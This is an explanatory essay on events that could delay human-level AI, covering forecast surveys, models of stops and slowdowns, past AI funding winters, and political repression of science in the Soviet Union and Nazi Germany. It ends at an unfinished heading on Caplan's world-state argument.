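# What could slow progress toward human-level AI

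## How a delay changes a forecast of human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable person. Researchers usually predict its arrival with a timeline forecast, which is a probability distribution over the arrival date. People often shorten the forecast to its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Many of these forecasts assume that work on AI continues undisturbed. But investors might withdraw their money, a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips, or governments or companies might decide to wait. How much such an event should change a forecast depends on its probability, its length and how it interferes with progress.

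Much of that interference affects compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. Algorithmic progress is the development of better methods, which achieve the same result with less compute. Multiplying compute by the gain from better methods gives effective compute. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of a baseline year, its effective compute is 4 × 10^26 operations in that year's terms. An embargo on chips reduces compute but, at least at first, doesn't change the gain from better methods.

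### What the surveys assume away

The best-known forecasts by researchers come from AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than human-level AI as defined above, since it covers physical tasks and adds a condition on cost. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the resulting curves. The average gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

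Respondents gave those dates assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The 2047 date is therefore conditional on there being no such disruption. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* attaches the same condition to its headline figure of 36.6 years. Others can easily omit this condition when they repeat the number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 2047 date without it.

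It is unclear exactly which events the clause excludes. A nuclear war is plainly a major negative disruption of science, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether a slump in AI investment or a treaty limiting training runs also counts. Some of them probably allowed for milder trouble in their dates, and anyone who adds a further delay for the same trouble counts it twice. Forecasts that extend a past trend raise a similar problem, because past recessions and chip shortages have already shaped the trend.

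The definition also excludes delays in adoption, which can matter a good deal in ordinary life. Respondents were asked to consider only feasibility, so a law that keeps AI out of hospitals would not delay human-level AI in this sense. For 39 narrower tasks, the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. A voluntary pause therefore would not change the date a task becomes feasible, as long as the laboratory could still do the work within a year.

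The 2023 survey contains a rough test of how much the disruption clause matters. A smaller group of 774 respondents estimated when machines could perform every human occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This event looks almost the same as HLMI, but the question had no disruption clause, and the median answer was 2116, sixty-nine years after the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. They suggest that respondents may expect major disruption to science. They also note that the occupations group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that some people may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

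Disruption seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the two distributions, judging by their early years. A straight line between the published HLMI points puts the chance at about 30% by 2037, while the occupations group gave only 10%. Disruption alone would explain that difference only if it delayed arrival past 2037 in two thirds of the cases where machines would otherwise have got there by then. It would be extraordinary for researchers to expect that much disruption to science in fourteen years. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions themselves, in which case it can't be used to measure the delay that researchers expect.

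Wording has large effects elsewhere in the survey too. Respondents put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away when they named a year for each given probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for each given year. Few of the interruptions people worry about would last as long as the 17-year difference between those answers. In the most recent round, with answers from December 2024, the HLMI median moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations moved to 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio. The two dates were still 56 years apart.

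### Early lists of obstacles

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by a runaway acceleration of progress that he called the singularity. He asked whether it could be avoided, and he took technical obstacles seriously. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than their colleagues believed. If they were right, the machines of 1992 might have fallen short of a brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers might then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

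Vinge dismissed political obstacles. He argued that each advance in automation brings such great economic and military advantages that a law against thinking machines merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. Even if he is right that a ban would not prevent the machines, it could still delay them. If the leading country withdraws and the runner-up is five years behind, they may arrive as much as five years later. Vinge's conclusion would still hold, but a forecast with a median ten years away would change substantially.

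Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines a "defeater" as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. This excludes cases where people lack the capacity in the first place, for instance because the problem is too hard. The two can be difficult to tell apart, since a severe energy shortage might block a capacity that people have, or it might mean that they never had it. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, where people lose the wish to build AI or actively prevent others from building it.

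Chalmers thought the motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Vinge made the same argument, but the people at West Point are close to the institution that would have to act. The argument is weaker for a disaster or a shortage that affects every competitor at once.

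Chalmers did not need to measure a delay, because he claimed only that human-level AI would come "before long", by which he meant within centuries, and a ten-year interruption would make little difference to that claim. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) did not need to measure one either. In *Intelligence Explosion*, they wrote of "speed bumps", a phrase that suggests a delay more than a cancellation. The speed bumps they listed were an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and disinclination.

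*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives a much longer and more concrete list of events that might happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI). A key marks the ones that might change how long AGI takes. For example, computing hardware might stagnate, or chip production might become so concentrated that one country, or a few together, could restrict AI research by controlling the supply. A pandemic or a nuclear exchange might slow research, an earthquake or a terrorist attack might destroy a chip factory, and governments might turn away from AGI as they did from human cloning. Kokotajlo called the list a brainstorm and spent only a few seconds on each probability he gave. The list is a useful inventory, but it leaves open how a given event would change the forecast date of AGI.

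### A stop, a slowdown and a permanent end

Let T be the date when human-level AI would arrive if nothing interfered, and let F(t) be the probability that T falls on or before date t. For example, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Other current forecasts are earlier or later, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

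The simplest interruption is a stop: progress halts for d years and then resumes at its old pace. If the stop begins before T, arrival moves to

T + d − c

where c is the time that developers recover afterwards. A three-year stop with one year of catch-up turns 2032 into 2034. Catch-up is possible because a stop seldom halts everything. Factories may go on making chips while a rule forbids large training runs, and the stored compute (a "hardware overhang") then speeds up the work once it resumes. A stop that begins after T changes nothing, so the earliest part of a forecast stays where it was.

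A slowdown behaves differently. Suppose that from year s onward progress runs at a fraction r of its normal pace. At full speed the remaining work would have taken T − s years; at the reduced speed it takes (T − s)/r years. Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

(T − s)(1/r − 1)

Suppose human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, but a slowdown beginning in 2028 halves the pace of progress. The delay is 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 years, so AI arrives in 2036. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2047, the same slowdown would delay it by nineteen years. This dependence on the original date is the main difference between a slowdown and a stop, which delays early and late arrivals by the same amount. People who expect AI soon and people who expect it late will therefore disagree about how much a given slowdown matters, even if they agree about its cause and severity.

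The formula applies if the slower pace lasts until human-level AI arrives. If progress instead returns to normal speed after w years, the delay is (1 − r)w years, so two years at half speed delay arrival by one year. If progress stops completely for w years, r is zero and the delay is w years.

The difficult part is estimating r, the slowed rate of progress as a fraction of the original rate. One way is to use effective compute. In a hypothetical case where compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute then only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold. Because this growth compounds, r is the ratio of the logarithms, log 6 / log 12, or about 0.72. If the slowdown begins in 2028 and human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, the delay is about a year and a half. If compute stops growing altogether but methods keep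 improving at the same rate, r falls to 0.44 and the delay is about five years.

This calculation treats the two factors as independent, which may be wrong. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need chips. Astral Codex Ten mentions, among the arguments for later dates, that a shortage of compute around 2028 could slow progress more than expected if algorithmic progress turns out to have relied on compute all along. In that case the true r would be lower than 0.72.

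Researchers' judgements do not narrow the range much. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. The answers varied widely for every input. So many people answered that progress would not have changed at all, or that all of it would have vanished, that the team suspects some misunderstood the question.

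The last shape is a permanent end. Let p be the probability that something stops the work for good before AI arrives, and suppose that this is as likely in worlds where AI was coming early as in worlds where it was coming late. Every value of the cumulative distribution then shrinks by the same factor:

new F(t) = (1 − p) F(t)

If the probability p that human-level AI never arrives is 0.2, the 2023 survey's 50% chance of arrival by 2047 falls to 40%. The new median is the date at which 0.8 × F(t) equals 0.5, where F(t) is the original forecast's probability of arrival by date t. The original forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival by that date. If p is one half or more, there is no median, because AI is at least as likely never to arrive as to arrive.

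Few disruptions would end work on AI permanently, but a long enough delay has the same effect on a forecast with a deadline. If a war delays human-level AI from 2040 to 2060, the answer to whether it arrives by 2045 changes from yes to no, just as it would if the work had ended permanently. Forecasters call such an event a derailment, meaning that it stops AI from arriving by a given date when it otherwise would have.

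The table applies each shape to the Astral Codex Ten forecast, with straight lines between its published points.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Certain three-year stop from 2028, no catch-up | 2027 | 2037 | 2048 |
| Half pace from 2028 onward | 2027 | 2040 | 2062 |
| 20% chance of a permanent end | 2029 | 2039–40 | after 2045 |

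The slowdown stretches the forecast most. It adds seventeen years to the date by which AI has a 75% chance of arriving, but does not change the chance of arrival by 2027. Of the three, only the permanent end lowers the chance of arrival by 2027, and that is partly an artefact of applying the whole 20% at once. If the risk instead recurs each year, AI may arrive first. With a 1% risk of a permanent end every year from 2026, AI that would otherwise arrive in 2034 has a 92% chance of arriving, compared with 83% for AI that would otherwise arrive in 2045. The chance is lower for the later date because more years have to pass without a permanent end.

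### Why the mean moves and the median may not

Most of the events on these lists are unlikely in any given decade, so forecasters usually have to adjust for something that probably will not happen. An event with a 10% chance of delaying AI by five years makes the mean date half a year later (0.1 × 5), whatever the shape of the forecast. How far the median moves depends on how the probability is spread around the middle of the forecast. If a forecaster was certain of 2032, the adjusted forecast gives a 90% chance of 2032 and a 10% chance of 2037, so the mean moves to the middle of 2032 and the median does not move. If the forecaster was slightly less sure, with about two thirds of the probability within two years either side of 2032, the median moves by about three months.

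The same event has a larger effect on a wide forecast, pushing the Astral Codex Ten median back by about nine months, which is more than the mean moves. That forecast spreads its probability thinly over the years after its median, so when the delay shifts some probability past the median, the median has to move further before half the probability falls before it again. Nine months is still very little compared with the eighteen years that the middle half of the forecast covers.

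There is also a limit to how far an unlikely delay can move the median. A 10% chance of a delay, however long, can't push the median past the date by which the original forecast gave a 55.6% chance of arrival, since 0.9 × 55.6% is 50%. In the same forecast, that date is the middle of 2036. The mean has no such limit, and a 10% chance of a fifty-year delay moves it by five years. A forecaster who publishes only a median therefore hides nearly all the difference between a small risk of a short interruption and a small risk of a very long one. The chances of arrival by particular dates show that difference better.

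Several small risks together can move the median forecast even when no single one would. Suppose ten independent events each have a 10% chance of causing a five-year delay, and the delays add up. The chance that none occurs is only 35%, and the median number of events is one. A forecaster who was otherwise certain of 2032 should therefore give a median of 2037.

The weak point in that sum is its assumption that the risks are independent. A war around a chip-making country could destroy factories, frighten investors and bring new trade restrictions in the same month. The resulting delays would overlap, so adding them would overstate the loss. When risks cluster, the chance of no disruption at all is also higher than if they were independent. Kokotajlo ran into this problem when he and Asya Bergal built a small program that draws random futures from his list, because the program treats the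 entries as independent. He suggested working forward five years at a time and revising the probabilities after each step based on what had already happened.

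## Loss of funding: the AI winters and today's dependence on investors

AI research has lost its funding before, so the effects are easier to study than those of a war or a treaty. An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall together. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major ones, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though at least one historian doubts that the earlier one took place.

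### The cuts of 1966 to 1976

The first large withdrawal of funding was from machine translation. For about a decade, American agencies had paid for programs to translate Russian scientific papers into English. In 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which published its report in November 1966. Hutchins (1996) summarises the findings in *ALPAC*. The committee saw no shortage of human translators. At one Air Force division, outside contractors took at least 65 days to return a document, while the machine system took 109 days, mainly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards.

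In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, published by the National Academies, the committee put government spending over ten years at "some $20 million". Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12–13 million, because the committee's total included conferences, a British group and a good deal of computer equipment. Substantial American funding then stopped for about twenty years, though not at the same time for every project. Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised, had received nothing since 1963, while the University of Texas carried on until 1975.

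In Britain, the Science Research Council had helped fund the AI department at Edinburgh University. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried that the field was not delivering, and it asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, to assess it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill presented his report, published in 1973, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed the ambitious work that tried to join the two, including robotics. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered this apparently independent report at the outset. Agar also cites a 1982 review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the slump in British AI lasted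 most of a decade.

Most American money for AI came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in the early 1970s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the tightening of this funding to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the department to basic research with a direct military use. After the Lighthill report, a review panel led DARPA to move money out of robotics. In 1971 DARPA also committed $3 million a year for five years to a project to develop computer programs that could understand continuous speech. One of them, HARPY, may have exceeded the targets, but nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand. DARPA ended the project without paying for the five-year continuation it had planned.

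Yet the National Research Council also found that DARPA's money for the three main university laboratories did not "cease or even diminish much". DARPA mainly changed the terms, asking for interim reports and tangible results. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field as a whole grew throughout. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership measures interest more than research, since people can join without a grant. Still, those numbers are hard to reconcile with a general collapse, and "winter" seems to describe what happened to a few prominent laboratories.

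### The collapse after 1987

AI funding returned in the 1980s because the United States feared Japanese competition. In 1982 the Japanese government and computer industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with AI at their core. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Program, committing $1 billion over ten years. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

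Companies meanwhile bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) describes the best-known one, XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Other firms sold the hardware. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both studied in *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), made expensive workstations for Lisp, the main programming language of American AI.

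General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon did the same work for less money, and the Lisp-machine market collapsed in 1987. Expert systems declined because firms that had bought them to automate expertise had to pay new experts to maintain them. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff doing this work. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle, and it later redirected its computing research towards numerical work such as weather modelling. The DARPA budget that included its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

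The Japanese government, by contrast, paid for the Fifth Generation project for its full ten years. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a *New York Times* report from June 1992 on the project's close, after it had spent $400 million and left many of its goals unmet. The rest of the computer industry had moved in another direction during those years, and the newspaper blamed the project's persistence for the outcome.

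Haigh describes the period that followed as a two-decade slump, at least in the United States and Britain. In South Korea, funding and publications rose during the same years. Even in the United States, the number of AI-related patents issued each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because rules on patenting algorithms became looser.

### How much time the winters cost

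In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec makes the strongest case that progress could be delayed for a long time. He measured the power of the computers that AI researchers used, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Each time the price of 1 MIPS fell, researchers bought a cheaper machine instead of a faster one.

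| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990, researchers could save little more by buying cheaper machines, and the computing power available to each AI program doubled roughly every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

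Moravec's prices allow a rough estimate of the loss. If a project had kept spending $3 million on each machine, and speed had risen in proportion to money, it would have had 30 MIPS in the early 1980s and 300 by the middle of the decade. Ordinary AI programs reached those speeds about twelve years later. The true delay was probably shorter, because three hundred workstations are less useful than one computer with their combined speed.

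Funding cuts explain only part of those twelve years. The stall began in the 1960s, when ARPA funding was generous, and continued through the mid-1980s, when federal spending more than doubled. Moravec partly blames tight budgets in the 1970s, when laboratories made do with ageing machines. He also blames the growing number of research groups, the popularity of having one's own computer, and a lingering belief that the old machines should have been fast enough. The field's total computing power rose a great deal, but researchers spread it thinly.

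Faster machines would have helped only if AI lacked computing power, and many researchers thought it didn't. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, published by Carnegie Mellon University, Moravec recalls that his supervisor, John McCarthy, considered existing computers sufficient for human-level intelligence and expected the missing piece to be theoretical. Moravec's best evidence against this is chess, which escaped the stall in computing power because computer companies lent chess programmers their most powerful machines for the publicity. The first full chess program, in 1958, played atrociously, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. But such search works unusually well in chess, so McCarthy could have accepted the result and still been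 right about language or vision.

If computing speed did matter, then by Moravec's estimates the winters delayed progress less than their length suggests. He estimated that the retina does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching a whole brain would take around 100 million MIPS. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS. By that estimate, no research budget of the 1970s or 1980s could have bought enough computing for human-level AI, unless programmers had found methods far more efficient than the ones he assumed.

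Speech recognition is a good test of how much a loss of funding delays progress, because the funding gap and the eventual product both have dates. James and Janet Baker developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon University under the DARPA programme that ended in the mid-1970s. DARPA did not return to speech on a large scale until 1984. In between, the Bakers worked at IBM, where their program took about an hour on a large computer to decode one spoken sentence. If the sentence lasted four seconds, keeping up with a speaker required a machine 900 times faster, or about ten doublings. Moravec gives eighteen months per doubling for the 1980s, so ten doublings would take fifteen years. The Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released its continuous dictation program for personal computers in 1997, roughly eighteen years after they left IBM. Hardware accounts for nearly all of that wait. More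 research money might have shortened the wait by producing a more efficient program, but probably not by the full length of the funding gap.

The history of neural networks, the basis of today's systems, supports the same conclusion. Much of the money lost after 1987 had been paying for other work, since the leading AI textbooks of the boom years ignored or dismissed neural networks. Research on them continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that supplanted expert systems gave researchers enough power to run networks with many layers. The fall in hardware prices that ruined the Lisp-machine makers thus helped neural-network research. A net delay of a few years seems more plausible than one of twenty, though nobody can test what steadier funding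 would have done.

### What a crash would do now

According to Haigh, early AI depended so heavily on its funders because a few laboratories did most of the work, needed large and expensive computers, and had nothing to sell that might have attracted other sponsors. The most capable systems still come from a few developers who need large and expensive computers. These developers now have paying customers, which makes them less dependent on any one official or committee, but many have also relied on investors to pay for models and data centres they could not yet afford from sales. Larger technology companies can use profits from their other businesses, and can also borrow.

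Revenue is only partial protection against a loss of funding. The expert-systems industry also had customers, including one that reported large savings, but it shrank once buyers counted the cost of maintenance. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares that boom with the present one in language models and notes that past busts reduced research funding along with commercial investment.

A crash would begin with money becoming more expensive to raise. If investors stop buying shares in AI companies and lenders ask for higher interest, a laboratory can no longer promise to rent a data centre that opens in two years, so the builder loses its tenant and cancels the project. Sites close to completion would probably still open, because their builders have already spent most of the money.

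When funding falls, the chips already installed stay in use. Their purchase price is already spent, so an owner earns more by renting them out at any rate above the cost of electricity and upkeep than by switching them off. If the owner goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the chips to somebody who will run them. Rents fall, and a laboratory whose budget has halved can keep all its compute if rents have halved too. This protection fades after some years, as chips fail and nobody replaces them.

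A loss of funding may reduce research by more than it reduces total compute, because a laboratory short of cash will protect the chips that serve paying customers and cut the experiments that bring in no money this year. On the other hand, continuing to develop ideas costs less than maintaining data centres. IBM continued working on speech recognition after DARPA had given up on it, and later projects built on Carnegie Mellon's work from the cancelled self-driving vehicle project.

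At the growth rates in the earlier example (fourfold a year for compute, threefold for methods), a crash that stopped compute growth for three years would delay human-level AI by about 1.7 years. If smaller research budgets also slowed the improvement in methods to twofold a year during the crash, the delay would be about 2.2 years. Even flat spending would buy more compute every year, so the stall that Moravec described would recur only if spending on each project fell as fast as the price of computing for decades.

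A funding crash may also be more likely when AI research is going badly. ALPAC, the Science Research Council and the buyers of expert systems all lost patience after disappointing results. If AI is close to human level, impressive results will tend to keep investors interested, so a crash is more likely if human-level AI was already going to arrive late. The risk of a crash should therefore push back the later dates in a forecast and barely change the early ones. But some cuts have had little to do with results. Congress restricted military research during the Vietnam War out of concern about the armed forces' influence on universities, and budget cuts under the Reagan administration helped shrink Strategic Computing. A recession or a rise in interest rates could likewise reduce AI funding even when research is going well.

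## Political repression and the possibility of a world totalitarian state

A government can stop research without cutting funding, by outlawing the ideas or dismissing the researchers. Totalitarian states, which try to control all public and private life and tolerate no independent institutions, have done both. In the mid-twentieth century, the Soviet Union turned against genetics and cybernetics within a few years of each other. Genetics took sixteen years to regain official approval, while the campaign against cybernetics collapsed much sooner.

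### Genetics and cybernetics in the Soviet Union

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes exist and claimed that plants inherit characteristics their parents acquired from the environment. He promised quick improvements in harvests, which won him Stalin's support. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, and he died in prison in 1943. Other geneticists went on working and arguing with Lysenko. The argument ended in August 1948, at a session of the agricultural academy that Lysenko headed. On the last day, he announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. After that, defending genetics meant contradicting the party. Universities and institutes dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and stopped teaching genetics.

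Stalin's death in 1953 did not end the ban, because Nikita Khrushchev, who succeeded him, also trusted Lysenko's advice on farming. Some geneticists found shelter with nuclear physicists, who needed to know how radiation damages heredity and were too valuable for the party to overrule. Official support for Lysenko ended only after other party leaders removed Khrushchev in October 1964. By then James Watson and Francis Crick had worked out DNA's structure in Cambridge, and laboratories in several countries were deciphering the genetic code. Soviet biology lost a generation of trained people to the ban, but elsewhere those sixteen years were among the most productive in genetics up to then.

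Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, overlapped with early work on AI. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Soviet newspapers and philosophers began attacking it in the early 1950s, partly because it compared people with machines, and in 1954 an official dictionary of philosophy called it a reactionary pseudoscience. A year later, the main Soviet philosophy journal printed a defence by two mathematicians and a military computer specialist. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council to promote cybernetics, led by an admiral who had worked on radar. The Communist Party's new programme of 1961 listed it among the technologies that would help build communism.

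Military need explains much of this speed. Soviet engineers were building electronic computers throughout the campaign, and the first began regular work in Kyiv in 1951. The armed forces wanted such machines to calculate missile trajectories and design nuclear weapons, and knew the American forces were using them too. Critics therefore mainly attacked Wiener's vocabulary and his comparisons between machines and living things. After Stalin died, officers and mathematicians could argue openly that the country was putting itself at a disadvantage against the United States.

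Usefulness alone did not protect a science, however. Genetics would have helped farming, which mattered at least as much as computing. But a bad harvest has many possible causes, so Lysenko could blame the weather or the farmers. A missile that misses its target is harder to explain away. Cybernetics also had no equivalent of Lysenko, a political favourite whose position depended on the ban on genetics.

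A ban on AI in one large country would probably be short, because armies want AI, companies sell it, and published tests let any government see how far behind it has fallen. In this respect, AI today is more like cybernetics, which the Soviet Union suppressed only briefly, than genetics. But a ruler's personal conviction kept genetics suppressed in the Soviet Union for years after its value was obvious abroad, and a ruler could hold a similar conviction about AI.

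### What the Nazi dismissals cost German science

The Soviet cases show how long a ban can last, but not how much research was lost. Better evidence comes from Germany, where the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities in April 1933. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to estimate how much scientists contribute to their departments in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016).

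Good departments attract both talented people and money for equipment, so it is hard to tell from a simple comparison of departments which of the two produces the results. The dismissals removed people, and Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed buildings and equipment, for reasons unrelated to how well a department was performing. Waldinger could therefore compare the later output of departments that had suffered different losses.

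Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical department is from the average). Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05. According to a summary published by LSE, the London university, losing "star scientists" did the most damage, and bombed departments had recovered by 1961. The effect of the dismissals persisted. Waldinger told Clarivate, a company that sells research data, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run".

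Teaching is one likely reason for that persistence, because a department that loses its best mathematicians also trains fewer people who could replace them. An earlier study of mathematics, *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010), used the expulsion of professors to measure how faculty quality affects doctoral students. A one-standard-deviation improvement in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

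The four-to-one ratio between people and equipment probably does not hold for AI. Science has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment, as the LSE summary notes, and an AI researcher without chips can test very little. More importantly, Waldinger measured losses to departments, and other countries gained some of what Germany lost. Hans Bethe, a physicist who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, was leading the theoretical division at Los Alamos ten years later, where the United States was building the atomic bomb. If a repressive government drove out its AI researchers, many of them would keep working abroad, and the world would lose much less progress than the country did.

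### Central control and progress in AI

Repression might slow AI even in a country that dismisses nobody. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist and historian at Oxford, argues in his book *How Progress Ends* that centralised control works for exploiting known technology but not for exploring new kinds. In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he explained that a Soviet aircraft engineer with a new idea could ask the Red Army for money, and then perhaps two or three other bodies. If they all refused, the idea went no further. In the United States, one venture capital firm turned Google down in 1999, but Google could try many others. Nobody knows early on which ideas will work, so a system with more independent funders tries more of them.

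Soviet nuclear weapons fit this account quite well. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that Stalin obtained them with amazing speed by making them the economy's top priority. But the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design supplied by spies, so the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States.

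The space programme fits Frey's argument less well. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. The programme's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had been a prisoner in Stalin's camps. Soviet engineers could learn from German rockets, and the physics of reaching orbit was well understood, so officials could set the goal and fund it without choosing between rival theories. Even so, a repressive state led the world in a new technology for several years.

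How far Frey's argument applies to AI depends on what remains to be discovered. If developers can reach human-level AI mainly by enlarging the systems they already have, the remaining work is to exploit known methods, which a centralised state could do about as well as anyone. But Frey told Chicago Booth that the returns from adding compute and data seem to be diminishing and that the field probably needs new ideas.

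Part of Frey's case rests on the ARC test, which measures how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he points out that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero. Scores have since risen a great deal, and the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model, from the American developer Anthropic, scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. This result weakens the evidence that AI had stalled, but it does not show that enlarging the older systems would have been enough, because developers changed their training methods over those years as well as adding compute.

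China is the most important current case. Frey attributes much of its growth after the late 1970s to provincial governors, who were free to try different institutions, and he thinks the concentration of power in Beijing since the 2010s has put that at risk. But he notes that Chinese AI models, which anyone can download and run, are gaining users around the world, and he takes this as a sign that the American lead is insecure.

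One of the podcast's hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, raised the further objection that Soviet scientists struggled to obtain even foreign scientific journals, whereas Chinese censors can filter out a small amount of political material and let the science through. Frey partly agreed. He thinks restrictions on international collaboration and China's difficulty in attracting foreign researchers now do more harm. If so, modern repression does less damage to research than Stalin's did, at least while scientists can still travel and publish abroad.

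A repressive government may also want AI for its own purposes. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested this for facial recognition in China. They combined data on AI firms with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*). Places with more unrest went on to buy more facial-recognition AI, and Beraja told MIT News that the buyers included municipal police departments. Beraja and colleagues also found that the purchases reduced later unrest and that the state's demand increased innovation in AI.

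The finding is strong evidence that autocracy doesn't always stifle AI, but weaker evidence that it speeds up progress towards human-level AI. Facial recognition is a narrow technology with an obvious use for the police, and autocracy could advance it while slowing work in fields that officials don't particularly need or where researchers fear giving offence. But the study identifies a motive for supporting AI that Soviet leaders lacked for genetics, since a government that relies on AI to stay in power is unlikely to ban it.

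The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books criticises Frey for being too generous to central planning. He argues that Soviet growth figures are mostly Communist Party claims. If so, centrally planned states may exploit known technology less well than Frey believes. A repressive country would then fall further behind, but this would not stop its competitors.

### Caplan's argument about a world state

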